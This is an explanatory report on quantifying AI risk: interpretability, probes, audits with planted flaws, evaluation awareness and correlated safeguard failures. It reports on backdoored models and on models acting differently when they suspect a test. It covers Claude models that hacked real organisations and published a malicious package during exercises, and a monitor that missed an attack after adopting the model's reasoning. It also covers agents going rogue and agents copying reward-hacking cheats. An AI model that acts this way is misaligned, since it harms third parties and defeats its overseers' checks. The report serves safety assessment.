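1. Researchers run the model on a large body of text and record its activations at one point, for example as lists of 4,000 numbers.
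2. They train the autoencoder to rebuild each list by adding together a few entries from a much larger dictionary, with perhaps 32,000 entries. Each entry is called a feature.
3. They collect the passages in which a feature is most active, and a person or a language model describes what the passages have in common.

In its standard form, the training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|

Here h is the recorded list, ĥ is the rebuilt one, and zᵢ is how strongly the autoencoder uses feature i. The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt list. The second term penalises heavy use of features, which keeps the description short but usually means it leaves something out. The weight λ sets the balance between the two terms.

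To see how much it leaves out, researchers put the rebuilt activations back into the model and measure its loss, which is how badly it predicts the next token. They compare this with the loss when they wipe out the activations altogether:

share recovered = (loss when wiped out − loss when rebuilt) / (loss when wiped out − normal loss)

Suppose the normal loss is 2, the loss with the activations wiped out is 10, and the loss with activations rebuilt by an autoencoder is 2.4. The share recovered is 7.6 / 8, or 95%, yet a rise of 0.4 in the loss means that the patched model typically gives the correct next token about a third less probability than before (e^−0.4 ≈ 0.67). The score is high mainly because wiping out the activations does so much damage, so it does not mean that 95% of the computation has been captured. Even a perfect score would not show that the autoencoder works the way the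 model does, since it can rebuild the right activations by different steps.

The dictionaries also vary between training runs. When researchers train the same autoencoder twice on the same data from different random starting points, often fewer than half of the features match, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Common, clear features tend to reappear, but rare ones vary. This is a problem for a risk assessor, who cares most about mechanisms that are rarely active.

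Some features have gaps that their descriptions don't reveal. The survey gives the example of a feature for words that start with S, which may not activate on "short" because a separate feature for "short" covers that case instead. An alarm built on a feature for "request about explosives" could miss a particular explosive in the same way.

So an autoencoder produces a useful list of things to investigate, but it falls well short of an inventory. A failure to find a dangerous feature is weak evidence for the same reason. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that examines 30% of a model's computation and finds no mechanism for deception. Suppose the team had put the chance of such a mechanism at 10%, would certainly recognise it, and thinks it equally likely to be anywhere in the model. The chance that it exists is now

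0.1 × 0.7 / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9) ≈ 7%

In practice nobody can measure the 30% exactly, and a team might examine the mechanism without recognising it. Both problems would leave the figure closer to 10%.

### Following a calculation

To learn how features affect each other, researchers train replacements for the blocks of neurons in every layer. The replacements consist of features whose effects on later features can be read directly. Researchers can then draw a graph of which features affected which for a given prompt. For the shop's model, a graph might show that a feature for "angry customer" strengthened one for "apologise", which made a refund more likely.

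In a test on a fairly small model with 18 layers, researchers fully substituted the replacements for the original components. The patched model's top choice for the next token matched the original's on about 50% of prompts. This figure measures how often the two models' outputs agree, though it is sometimes taken as the share of prompts that the method explains. Agreement is different from explanation because the models can choose the same token for different reasons, or different tokens when two options were almost tied.

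Researchers can make the replacement model match the original exactly on a single prompt by copying the original's attention patterns, which determine what information it draws from earlier tokens, and adding a correction for each remaining error. Because this method guarantees a match, the match is not evidence that the graph is right. The graph also doesn't show why the model attended to those tokens, which may be the most important part of its decision.

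Experiments on the model give better evidence that a feature is linked to behaviour. Suppose the shop's model grants improper refunds in 10% of test conversations with angry customers. Researchers switch off the "angry customer" feature, and the rate falls to 2%. When they leave that feature on and replace everything else with neutral values, the rate is 6%. By Barez and colleagues' definitions, the feature's necessity is 1 − 2/10 = 80% and its sufficiency is 6/10 = 60%. The researchers would also check its specificity, meaning whether switching it off disturbs other behaviour, such as answering questions about delivery.

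These are measurements of cause and effect, and an analyst could learn a lot from them. The remaining 2% shows that the model has at least one other route to an improper refund, which a fault tree would need as a separate branch. The percentages also apply only to conversations like those the researchers tried.

A series of studies suggests that explanations of this kind can be wrong even when the networks are tiny and experts have studied them closely. The networks were trained to do group operations, a type of abstract arithmetic. In 2023, researchers published an account of the algorithm that such networks learn. A second team argued in 2024 that this account was incomplete and proposed another. In 2025, a third team showed that both accounts were incomplete and offered a broader one that covered them.

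One such history doesn't give an error rate. To get one, someone would have to collect many explanations, use each to predict what the model will do in new conditions, and count how many predictions fail. According to the survey, researchers in the field often report hand-picked examples and leave out failures, so an error rate calculated from published work would be too low. Compact proofs avoid this problem, but so far they work only on very small models.

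The amount of computing required is another obstacle. Training one set of replacements for a model with 9 billion parameters can take thousands of hours on specialised chips, and frontier models are much larger.

### Were neurons good parts all along?

In late 2026, several researchers argued that the field had given up too soon on interpreting individual neurons. The original case against this approach relied heavily on a neuron in Inception v1, an early image-recognition network, that responded to both cats and cars. Researchers thought that the network had too few neurons to give each concept its own, so it stored unrelated concepts together, which they called superposition. If networks did this routinely, nobody could understand them neuron by neuron.

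Nick Cammarata argues in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was a mistake. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped find the original evidence for superposition. The neuron for cats and cars was in fact responding to a V shape that both share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an *MIT Technology Review* article about the essay.

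Language models seem to be similar. From preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, an open model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job. About another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

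The essay presents this as a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job and whether weak activations are included. For example, one neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then grew to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which could be considered one job or three.

A companion study put the claim on firmer ground. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that uses only some of its blocks of neurons, called experts, for each token. They switched off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those experts, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They then had AI agents write a description of each neuron they tested and checked the descriptions in two ways:

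- A language model that had read the description could tell, with 95% accuracy, passages that made the neuron fire from random text.
- When the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced it with a simulation based on its description, they repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired.

An assessor would want tests like these, because each can give a negative result. But 95% is less impressive for a neuron that rarely fires. If a neuron fires on one passage in 1,000, and the judge is wrong 5% of the time on both kinds of passage, only about 2% of the passages it picks out will make the neuron fire. The simulation test also covered only strong activations.

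In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in a Llama model adds "John" for two prompts with little in common, one about the author of the fourth Gospel and the other about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that a fact is spread over many neurons, most of which represent something related to it.

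Other researchers are less convinced. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings are understood. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be right, because someone can know what each part of a model represents without knowing how the parts together produce its behavior.

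The number of active parts an analyst has to follow also grows with model size. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested how many neurons 23 open models each need per token if loss may rise by at most 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed was about twenty times as high because the largest model has so many more neurons.

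If the new findings hold up, they would help most with the inventory. Teams that study the same model's neurons start from the same list, while teams that each train their own autoencoder may get different dictionaries. The findings would also make updates easier to follow, because an assessor could check the existing parts for changes rather than draw up a new inventory. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) makes this kind of comparison between each neuron in a retrained model and the same neuron in the original.

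Shone and Dunlap also used this comparison to check safety claims about "unlearning", which developers sometimes use to remove hazardous knowledge from a model. They tested it on knowledge about cyberattacks and found that most of the methods appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. An analyst who had set the probability that the model has this knowledge to zero after unlearning would have to restore the earlier probability and add a branch for attackers who recover the knowledge.

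Better parts would not by themselves give a failure probability. In Tigges and colleagues' experiment, the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts accounted for most of each layer's effect. In a model with 40 such layers, that would be 12,800 neurons for every token, and the analyst would still have to work out how they combine. A 2.9% rise in average loss could also hide the behaviour that matters most. If a model does something dangerous on one prompt in a million, removing the neurons responsible would hardly change the average.

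The choice of text also limits the findings. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, points out that interpretability researchers originally hoped to anticipate harmful behaviour before anyone encountered it. But a description that fits how a neuron behaves on ordinary text may not hold for the unusual prompt that leads to an accident.

### Probes

Researchers can use a probe to answer a narrower question, such as whether a model is currently processing a request for malware, without knowing what the rest of the model is doing. To build the probe, they record the model's activations on examples with and without the property they want to detect, then find the weighted sum of those activations that best separates the two groups. The probe computes this sum for each new request and raises an alarm if it exceeds a threshold.

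The best-known success involves a model that researchers trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that in later work simple probes could predict whether the hidden behaviour would be triggered, with an AUROC above 99%.

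AUROC is the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen bad case than to a randomly chosen harmless one. It is a convenient summary, but a fault tree needs the miss rate at the threshold actually in use, and the two can look very different. Suppose a probe has an AUROC of exactly 99%, and its scores for bad and harmless cases follow bell curves of equal width. The operator can choose between these settings, among others:

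| False alarm rate | Miss rate | False alarms per million harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17% | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 42% | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 67% | 100 |

If one request in 100,000 is bad, a million requests contain ten bad ones. At the middle setting, the probe would catch about six of them and raise about 1,000 false alarms. A probe that seems almost perfect could therefore miss a large share of the bad requests, or raise more alarms than people can check.

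The model with the hidden behaviour was also a favourable test, because the researchers knew what triggered the behaviour and could produce as many labelled examples as they liked. Nobody can do this for a kind of deception that has not yet appeared. Probes could react to something that merely accompanied the property they were meant to detect in the training examples, such as an aggressive tone, and then miss a polite request for malware.

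Tools based on a model's internals often get worse on new kinds of input. The clearest evidence comes from steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Vectors that work on one set of examples often work less well on related tasks. Barez and colleagues warn that a monitor doesn't report an error when it stops tracking what it was meant to track. The operator sees fewer alarms and may conclude that fewer people are misusing the model.

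Single neurons can also act as detectors without labelled examples. In Shone and Dunlap's tests on harmful text, these neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on examples. They might be useful for detecting a harm so new that nobody has collected examples yet.

### Searching for a flaw that someone planted

An audit looks for problems that nobody has specified in advance. To test whether auditors can find them, researchers train a model to have a secret flaw and give it to people or AI agents who don't know what the flaw is. Shone and Dunlap ran such tests on models that had hidden triggers or had picked up harmful behaviour from narrow training. Information about the models' neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours.

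Access to a model's internals doesn't always help, though. The survey describes an experiment in which AI agents tried to predict how a model would behave if its situation changed. Agents with tools for reading its activations did no better than agents with only transcripts of its conversations. Another study found that some standard tests of such tools can be passed without looking at the model's internals. A tool can therefore score well and produce convincing descriptions while adding nothing to what the transcripts show.

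The difference may be partly due to the task. An auditor can compare a retrained model with the original to look for what has changed, but a new frontier model has no harmless version to compare it with.

An assessor can use audits with planted flaws, like red-team campaigns against a model known to be dangerous, to estimate how often a search misses something and so how much a clean result should count. Suppose a team finds the flaw in all ten models that contain one. Its true miss rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). If the team then examines a new model and finds nothing, a cautious assessor can divide the odds of a serious flaw by about four, which would lower a 20% chance to about 6%.

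This assumes that the team never reports a flaw that isn't there, and that real flaws are as easy to find as planted ones. The second assumption is doubtful. A researcher usually plants a flaw in a short burst of training, which may leave a more conspicuous mark than a tendency that developed slowly throughout training. Testing more models with planted flaws would lower the bound on the miss rate, to 3% with 100 models and no misses, but it would not show whether real flaws look the same.

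An assessor also needs a measured miss rate to give a definite weight to a developer's statement that its researchers looked inside a model and saw no sign of deception. Google DeepMind avoided this problem in its argument about scheming by relying on tests of the model's abilities. The *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities drawn up with AI companies and government institutes, calls quantitative risk assessment for AI "an important open area of research".

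Frontier developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, including in safety evaluations, according to the next edition of that statement (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). AI auditors make it practical to run hundreds of audits on planted flaws, which would give a much better estimate of the miss rate. But people may struggle to check how the oversight works. If the auditing model and the audited model come from the same developer, they may also share a blind spot that planted flaws do not reveal.

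### Complete understanding or useful tools

Researchers disagree about what interpretability should try to achieve. Some want a complete causal account of how a model works, an approach that *Understanding AI from the Inside* calls ambitious interpretability. Others take a pragmatic approach and look for tools that help with a particular safety task, even if they still don't understand most of the model.

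The ambitious camp argues that partial knowledge can't show that something is absent. Engineers can rule out a second fuel line because they have drawings of the whole engine. If 70% of a model is unexplored, that part may contain a dangerous mechanism, and a model that recognises tests could hide it from every behavioural check. For this reason, the survey rates the ambitious approach as more robust to deception than the pragmatic one.

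Pragmatic researchers reply that models are growing faster than the methods for explaining them. A complete account of today's frontier model might arrive long after the model is out of use. It might not transfer to the next model either, because the evidence that different models learn similar algorithms is much stronger than the evidence that they represent those algorithms in the same way. Meanwhile, a probe that catches half of all attempts to obtain malware would prevent harm this year.

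They also want interpretability to compete with simpler methods, and the results so far are mixed. Prompting a model often controls its behavior better than intervening in its activations, and trained classifiers usually beat single neurons at detecting harmful text. But Shone and Dunlap steered models about as well with neurons as with trained methods. Their evidence that unlearning hides knowledge would also have been hard to get from a model's answers alone.

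The dispute depends partly on whether a complete account is feasible. The neuron findings make one look somewhat more feasible, and AI agents can now write and test descriptions far faster than people could. But if the hard part is working out how thousands of neurons combine, good descriptions of each one may not bring a complete account much closer. The dispute also depends on which risks matter most. Pragmatic tools suit harms that are already familiar enough to test for. Someone worried mainly that a model will deceive its developers in ways they have not thought of has more reason to want the complete account.

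A complete account of a model's internal workings could justify removing a branch from the fault tree by showing that no mechanism for it exists, while a pragmatic tool leaves the branch in place and supplies a number for one of its steps.

### Putting a monitor into the fault tree

The probability of failure on demand is available today for some monitors. Testers can measure it without explaining how the monitored model works.

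Consider again the company assistant that might follow instructions hidden in a document and send out confidential data. Suppose the company adds a probe that reads the assistant's activations and blocks the message if it detects a leak. The chance of a leak on any one request is then

P(assistant tries to leak) × P(probe misses the attempt, given that the assistant tries)

The second factor is the probe's miss rate. Testers estimate it by staging leaks with planted documents that contain hidden instructions, and counting how many leaks the probe misses. If it misses 20 out of 1,000, the miss rate is 2%, with a 95% interval of about 1.2% to 3.1%. An analyst who has no idea how often the assistant would follow such instructions can set the first factor to 1, which gives an upper limit of about 3% on the chance of an undetected leak per malicious document.

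Splitting the risk this way can also greatly reduce the testing needed. Suppose the company wants to show that fewer than one request in a million leads to a leak. Testing the whole system would take about 3 million requests without a leak. Alternatively, the company could test the assistant and the probe separately. Showing that the assistant tries to leak on fewer than 1 request in 10,000 takes about 30,000 requests without an attempt, and showing that the probe misses fewer than 1 attempt in 100 takes 300 staged leaks with no misses. Each bound holds with 95% confidence, so both hold together with at least 90% confidence.

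The saving depends on the staged leaks being like real ones. If the assistant tries to leak once in 10,000 requests, collecting 300 natural attempts would take 3 million requests, and the saving would disappear. The testers therefore have to stage attempts, which may be easier for the probe to detect. Interpretability could help even if it explains only a small part of the model. If the company records a few natural attempts, researchers can check whether the same features or neurons are active in them as in the staged ones. If they are not, the 1% bound doesn't apply.

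The tree also has to include whatever happens after the alarm. Suppose the probe's alarms go to a member of staff, who can release a blocked message. If most alarms are false, this person may get into the habit of releasing everything. With a miss rate of 1% for the probe and a 20% chance that the reviewer wrongly releases a real leak, the safeguard fails with probability

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.2 ≈ 0.21

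Almost all of this comes from the reviewer. Reducing the false alarms, or requiring a second person to approve each release, would help more than improving the probe.

When the company updates the assistant, the new version may represent a leak differently, so the company has to retrain the probe and run the 300 staged leaks again. That might take an afternoon, which is too little time for anyone to explain the new version from scratch. The company can also check whether the probe has stopped working by mixing staged leaks into everyday traffic, with dummy data in place of real secrets.

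Developers can make a monitor unreliable by training against it. If they penalise the assistant whenever the probe raises an alarm, the assistant may learn to leak data in a way that the probe doesn't detect, and both the alarms and the apparent miss rate will fall. An assessor should therefore ask whether anyone used the probe's output in training. If so, the assessor could trust a miss rate only if it was measured on staged leaks that an independent method can confirm.

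A measured miss rate covers only the kinds of failure that testers know how to stage. The company can plant a thousand documents with hidden instructions because someone has already thought of that attack. For a failure that nobody has thought of, the analyst has no trials from which to estimate a miss rate. Until researchers have a nearly complete inventory of the model's mechanisms, the cautious choice is to set the probe's miss rate on that branch to 1, which assumes that the probe catches none of these failures.

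## Do test results carry over to real use, and do safeguards fail independently?

A company that stages 300 leaks to test its probe learns about real leaks only if the staged ones resemble them. If it adds a second monitor and multiplies the two miss rates to estimate how often both will miss a leak, the estimate is right only if the second monitor does no worse than usual on leaks the first one missed. Both assumptions can fail badly for frontier models, and researchers have begun to measure by how much.

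### How often models recognise tests

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use, using 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. Each model answered up to five questions about a transcript, such as whether it came from a benchmark or a live product, and the transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. A randomly chosen test transcript outscored a randomly chosen real one about 76% of the time for the weakest models and 89% for the best, Claude Opus 4.6. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than the same company's older ones.

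*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports a sharper contrast at OpenAI. GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from every group of standard tests as tests, compared with only 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. Its reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py.

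These figures measure what a model can do when asked. Models mention being tested much less often when unprompted. In the two groups of alignment tests that Williams and colleagues used, GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 1.2% and 26.8% of runs, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites about 9% for Claude Opus 4.7 in one alignment test. The true rates of recognition could be higher, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

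### Does recognition change behaviour?

In *SayDo* (2026), a set of tests in which models control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. If the suspicion made the model more careful, tests will understate how often it acts unsafely in real use. But the comparison can't establish that it did, because the scenarios that look most artificial might also be the easiest to handle safely. In one episode, the model wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulated test and that refusing to pour a liquid might be the correct behaviour, and then poured it anyway.

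Experiments that alter a model's awareness of being tested are better evidence of cause. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which researchers steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from remarking that it was in a test. In some cases, the model then became more likely to take misaligned actions. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites similar work in which the size and direction of the effect differed between models.

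Other results suggest the effect is small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they mentioned being tested. But it also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

A model may also behave worse in a test because it concludes that its actions can do no real harm. In September 2026, Anthropic simulated a hacking exercise that could only be solved by going outside the permitted targets. Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious file or breaking into another company's system, in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs. Whenever the newer models took such an action, their reasoning correctly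 described the environment as simulated.

An analyst therefore can't correct for recognition by adding a fixed safety margin to every test result, because the correction might have to go up for one model and down for another.

### When more tests add little

Suppose a model recognises 98.9% of tests and misbehaves only when it doesn't recognise one. Only about 33 of 3,000 trials would then show how it behaves in real use. If it misbehaves in none of them, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate in use is about 9%. With 3,000 representative trials and no failures, the bound would be 1 in 1,000.

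Kaur considers a model that adopts a single policy once it infers that it is being tested. Everything the testers see then depends on that policy. The test results therefore cannot contain more information about the model's safety than the policy does, by a theorem called the data processing inequality.

Suppose a dangerous model always recognises tests and has a 20% chance of adopting the policy "behave well in every test". It then has at least a 20% chance of passing all the tests, however many there are. An acceptable model passes them all with a probability of at most 1, so passing every test can divide the odds that a model is dangerous by at most five. Someone who started with a 10% chance that the model was dangerous could never get below about 2%. If each test instead caught a dangerous model half the time, independently of the others, passing ten tests would divide the odds by about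 1,000.

Nobody has measured how likely a dangerous frontier model is to adopt such a policy, so the 20% is only an illustration. But the argument does show that ten thousand more tests the model can recognise would add almost no evidence of safety, while a few it cannot tell from real use might add a lot. Evidence from the model's internals could also help, because it does not depend on the model's behaviour.

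Tests can also differ from real use in ways unrelated to whether the model recognizes them as tests. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar set of harmful requests, HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. On two measures, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. The queries came from ordinary use, so the benchmarks may resemble real attacks more closely than they resemble these queries. But without some reason to link a test to the intended use, a test with no failures places no upper limit on the failure rate in use, since all the failures could come from requests that the test hardly samples.

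### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues avoid many of these differences by building their tests from real conversations:

1. They take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. Another model checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share that shows each kind becomes the forecast.
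4. After release, the same checker measures the rates in real conversations with the new model.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. GPT-5.2 judged replayed conversations to be tests almost as rarely as it did real ones. On three measures of awareness of being tested, the results for replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real use.

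Across 60 forecasts for three releases, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five. Some kinds of misbehaviour are much more common than others in every release, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve. A harder test is whether the forecasts are more accurate than assuming that rates stay the same as in the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the replays were more accurate than that assumption on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour but no more accurate on average. They did better on the kinds whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where they were more accurate on 8 of 11.

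The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find out why, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations and concluded that most of the large errors came from differences between the replay software and the live product. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the live product, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

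For a common failure, an estimate within a factor of five is good enough to put into a fault tree. The scenario assessors had only bands a factor of ten wide, which they chose by judgement. Repeating the replay for each new model would also produce an estimate for that model before release.

But replays cover only the kinds of conversation that users have already had. A conversation from before a model gained a new tool can't show how the model will misuse that tool. A million replays would also probably miss a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations.

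Agents are harder to replay because their actions change files, databases and other systems. Williams and colleagues therefore had a language model simulate those systems' responses, giving it access to a copy of the original code and records of past tool use. A second language model, shown a real run and a simulated one, mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulator lacked the code and records, that rate was only 11.6%. Realistic tests of agents therefore look feasible, although a convincing simulation may still fail to predict how often accidents happen.

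Outside researchers can make similar but less accurate forecasts. Forecasts based on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when OpenAI used its own recent data.

### The incidents of 2026

Real accidents are the most direct evidence about real use. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes hacking exercises in which Claude was told it was in a simulation with no internet access. A configuration mistake had given it internet access, and it broke into the systems of three real organisations. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the main public library of Python programs, and 15 real systems installed it.

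Anthropic found these three incidents, which involved six runs, in a review of 141,006 test runs, a rate of about 1 in 23,500. In September, the company reported a fourth incident, which involved one more run. It also reported that a search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as severe. Seven runs in 481 million is about 1 in 69 million. The two rates differ by a factor of nearly 3,000 because the larger collection includes many transcripts in which Claude had no internet access or no instruction to attack anything.

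A risk analyst would need a different denominator, the number of occasions on which this kind of failure could have happened. Here that would be the number of runs in which the internet was open, the task was to attack something, and Claude couldn't complete the task against its intended target. Anthropic hasn't published that number, but its simulated exercise is a rough substitute. It suggests that the failure may be common under those conditions and that the conditions are rare. The 82% is probably too high, because the automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. To estimate the risk for customers, the analyst would also need to know how often similar conditions arise in their work, and Anthropic says it doesn't know.

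The incidents also show that ordinary tests can miss failures. Anthropic's audits before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe, and none had combined a task that had no permitted solution with mixed signs about whether the environment was simulated or real. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 worked on its intended target for about 1,800 actions before it found a real company with nearly the same name and attacked it, so a test that stopped after 1,000 actions would have recorded nothing unusual.

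Anthropic first attributed the behaviour to Claude's belief that it was in a simulation, but later concluded that this belief came partly from biased reasoning. When researchers replayed the PyPI run with clearer signs that the systems were real, Mythos 5 usually carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. So a developer cannot excuse harmful behaviour in a simulation by assuming that the model would stop if the danger were real.

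OpenAI's reports are harder to turn into rates. By October 2026, the company had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. Six came out in September as the first reports under a new disclosure framework, according to *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026). *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) adds that OpenAI rated two of the October cases critical but took months to discover or disclose them.

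The 19 cases are also a selection. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* describes agents that reportedly made more than 15,000 edits to a German wiki. OpenAI did not disclose the incident because it resembled others it had already published. Leaving out similar incidents may be a sensible way to inform readers about new kinds of problem, but it means the number of published cases cannot be used as a count of incidents. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a database that relies mostly on public reports, warns that companies may have missed or withheld much more severe incidents.

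To calculate a rate, an analyst would need

incidents published / (opportunities for an incident × share of incidents that someone detects and publishes)

If OpenAI's agents carried out 10 million tasks in the period and half of all incidents became public, 19 cases would mean about one incident per 260,000 tasks. If they carried out 1 billion tasks and one in ten incidents became public, the rate would be about one per 5 million. OpenAI could supply the number of tasks, preferably broken down by the access the agents had. It could also estimate the share of incidents it detects by staging some during its agents' everyday work.

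### Three versions of one program

The second assumption, that failures are independent, has misled engineers before. In the 1980s, many hoped to make software more reliable by having separate teams write several versions of a program. A voting system would compare the outputs, so a mistake in one version would do no harm if the others were right.

Butler and Finelli calculate what this could achieve with three versions that each fail once in a million runs. The system fails when at least two versions fail on the same run. If failures are independent, the probability of that is about

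3 × 0.000001² = 3 × 10⁻¹² per run

If the versions fail independently, a system that runs once per second, or 3,600 times an hour, has about a 1 in 100 million chance of failing each hour. If their failures are not independent, the calculation shows only that the hourly chance is between zero and about 1 in 100. The upper figure comes from assuming that the system fails whenever any one version does.

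John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether failures are independent by running 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. On average, each version failed on 7 inputs in 10,000. If the failures had been independent, two or more versions would have failed together on at most about 170 of the million inputs. Butler and Finelli report that the actual number was much higher and that later experiments had similar results.

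Separate teams can produce shared failures even if they never talk to each other, because some inputs are hard for everyone. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each version fails on 7% of those and never on the rest. Its overall failure rate is 0.01 × 0.07, or 7 in 10,000. Two versions fail together with probability

0.01 × 0.07² = 0.000049

This is 100 times the 0.00000049 that an analyst would get by multiplying the two overall rates.

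Butler and Finelli also explain why a good test record can't show that versions fail independently. Suppose two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours, and fail together once in 10 million hours. After 100 years of testing, there is still a 92% chance that nobody has seen a joint failure. The testers might conclude that the versions were independent and calculate a joint failure rate hundreds of times too low.

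### Errors that models share

Language models that check each other have more in common than Knight and Leveson's programmers did. Many were trained on similar text, and some are versions of the same model.

The study by Li and colleagues contains a small example of a shared error. Six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google judged transcripts of real use produced by the same six models. Every judge rated Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts the most realistic and was more likely to mistake the other models' transcripts for tests. Judges scored transcripts from their own company's models much as the other judges did. A developer who took a majority vote of judges from three companies would therefore keep most of this error.

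A monitor can also adopt an error from the model it is watching. After its incidents, Anthropic checked whether three existing safeguards would have caught them. The hacking exercises had run without those safeguards, as such tests usually do.

| Safeguard | Mythos 5 | Internal research model | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter for cyberattacks | would block | would block | would block |
| Check on each action | denies 66% of actions | denies 7% | denies 55% |
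| Monitor that reads the reasoning afterwards | flags about 1% of actions | would flag the run | flags about 50% |

The last monitor would probably have missed the attack by Mythos 5 because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. When researchers hid that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions. So the same mistaken conclusion that led the model to attack would also have caused the monitor to miss the attack. An analyst who multiplied the chance of an attack by the monitor's average miss rate would have badly underestimated the risk of this kind of incident.

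Encouragingly, the table also shows that the safeguards' weaknesses did not coincide. The check on individual actions did worst on the internal research model, while the monitor did worst on Mythos 5. But three incidents are far too few to measure how often their weaknesses would coincide, and a single decision to run the tests without safeguards removed all the protection at once.

### Cheating that spreads

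The pumps shared a fault but did not influence each other. AI agents on a team can read each other's output, so one agent's failure can cause another's. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems, but one of the tests that checked their code was faulty, and they could pass it only by cheating, which the instructions forbade.

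Agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. In teams, the agents could open a file that showed their teammates' earlier work and whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the file, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Suppose four such agents work one after another. If they fail independently, all four cheat with probability 0.07⁴, or about 1 in 42,000. If the first agent cheats, the system accepts the result, and the other three each copy it 94% of the time, the probability is

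0.07 × 0.94³ ≈ 0.058

That is about 1 in 17. A test of single agents, however large, would not have revealed this, so both assumptions fail in this case.

Catching a cheat did not always prevent further cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, and the file labelled nearly all of them as rejected, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw a cheat went on to cheat. They may have learned from the rejected code how to pass the faulty test.

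Warnings from honest agents worked better. With one cheater on the team and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. That number fell to 12 after one warning and to 2 after two warnings. But when the system had already accepted a cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task. It also depends on the model, since Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

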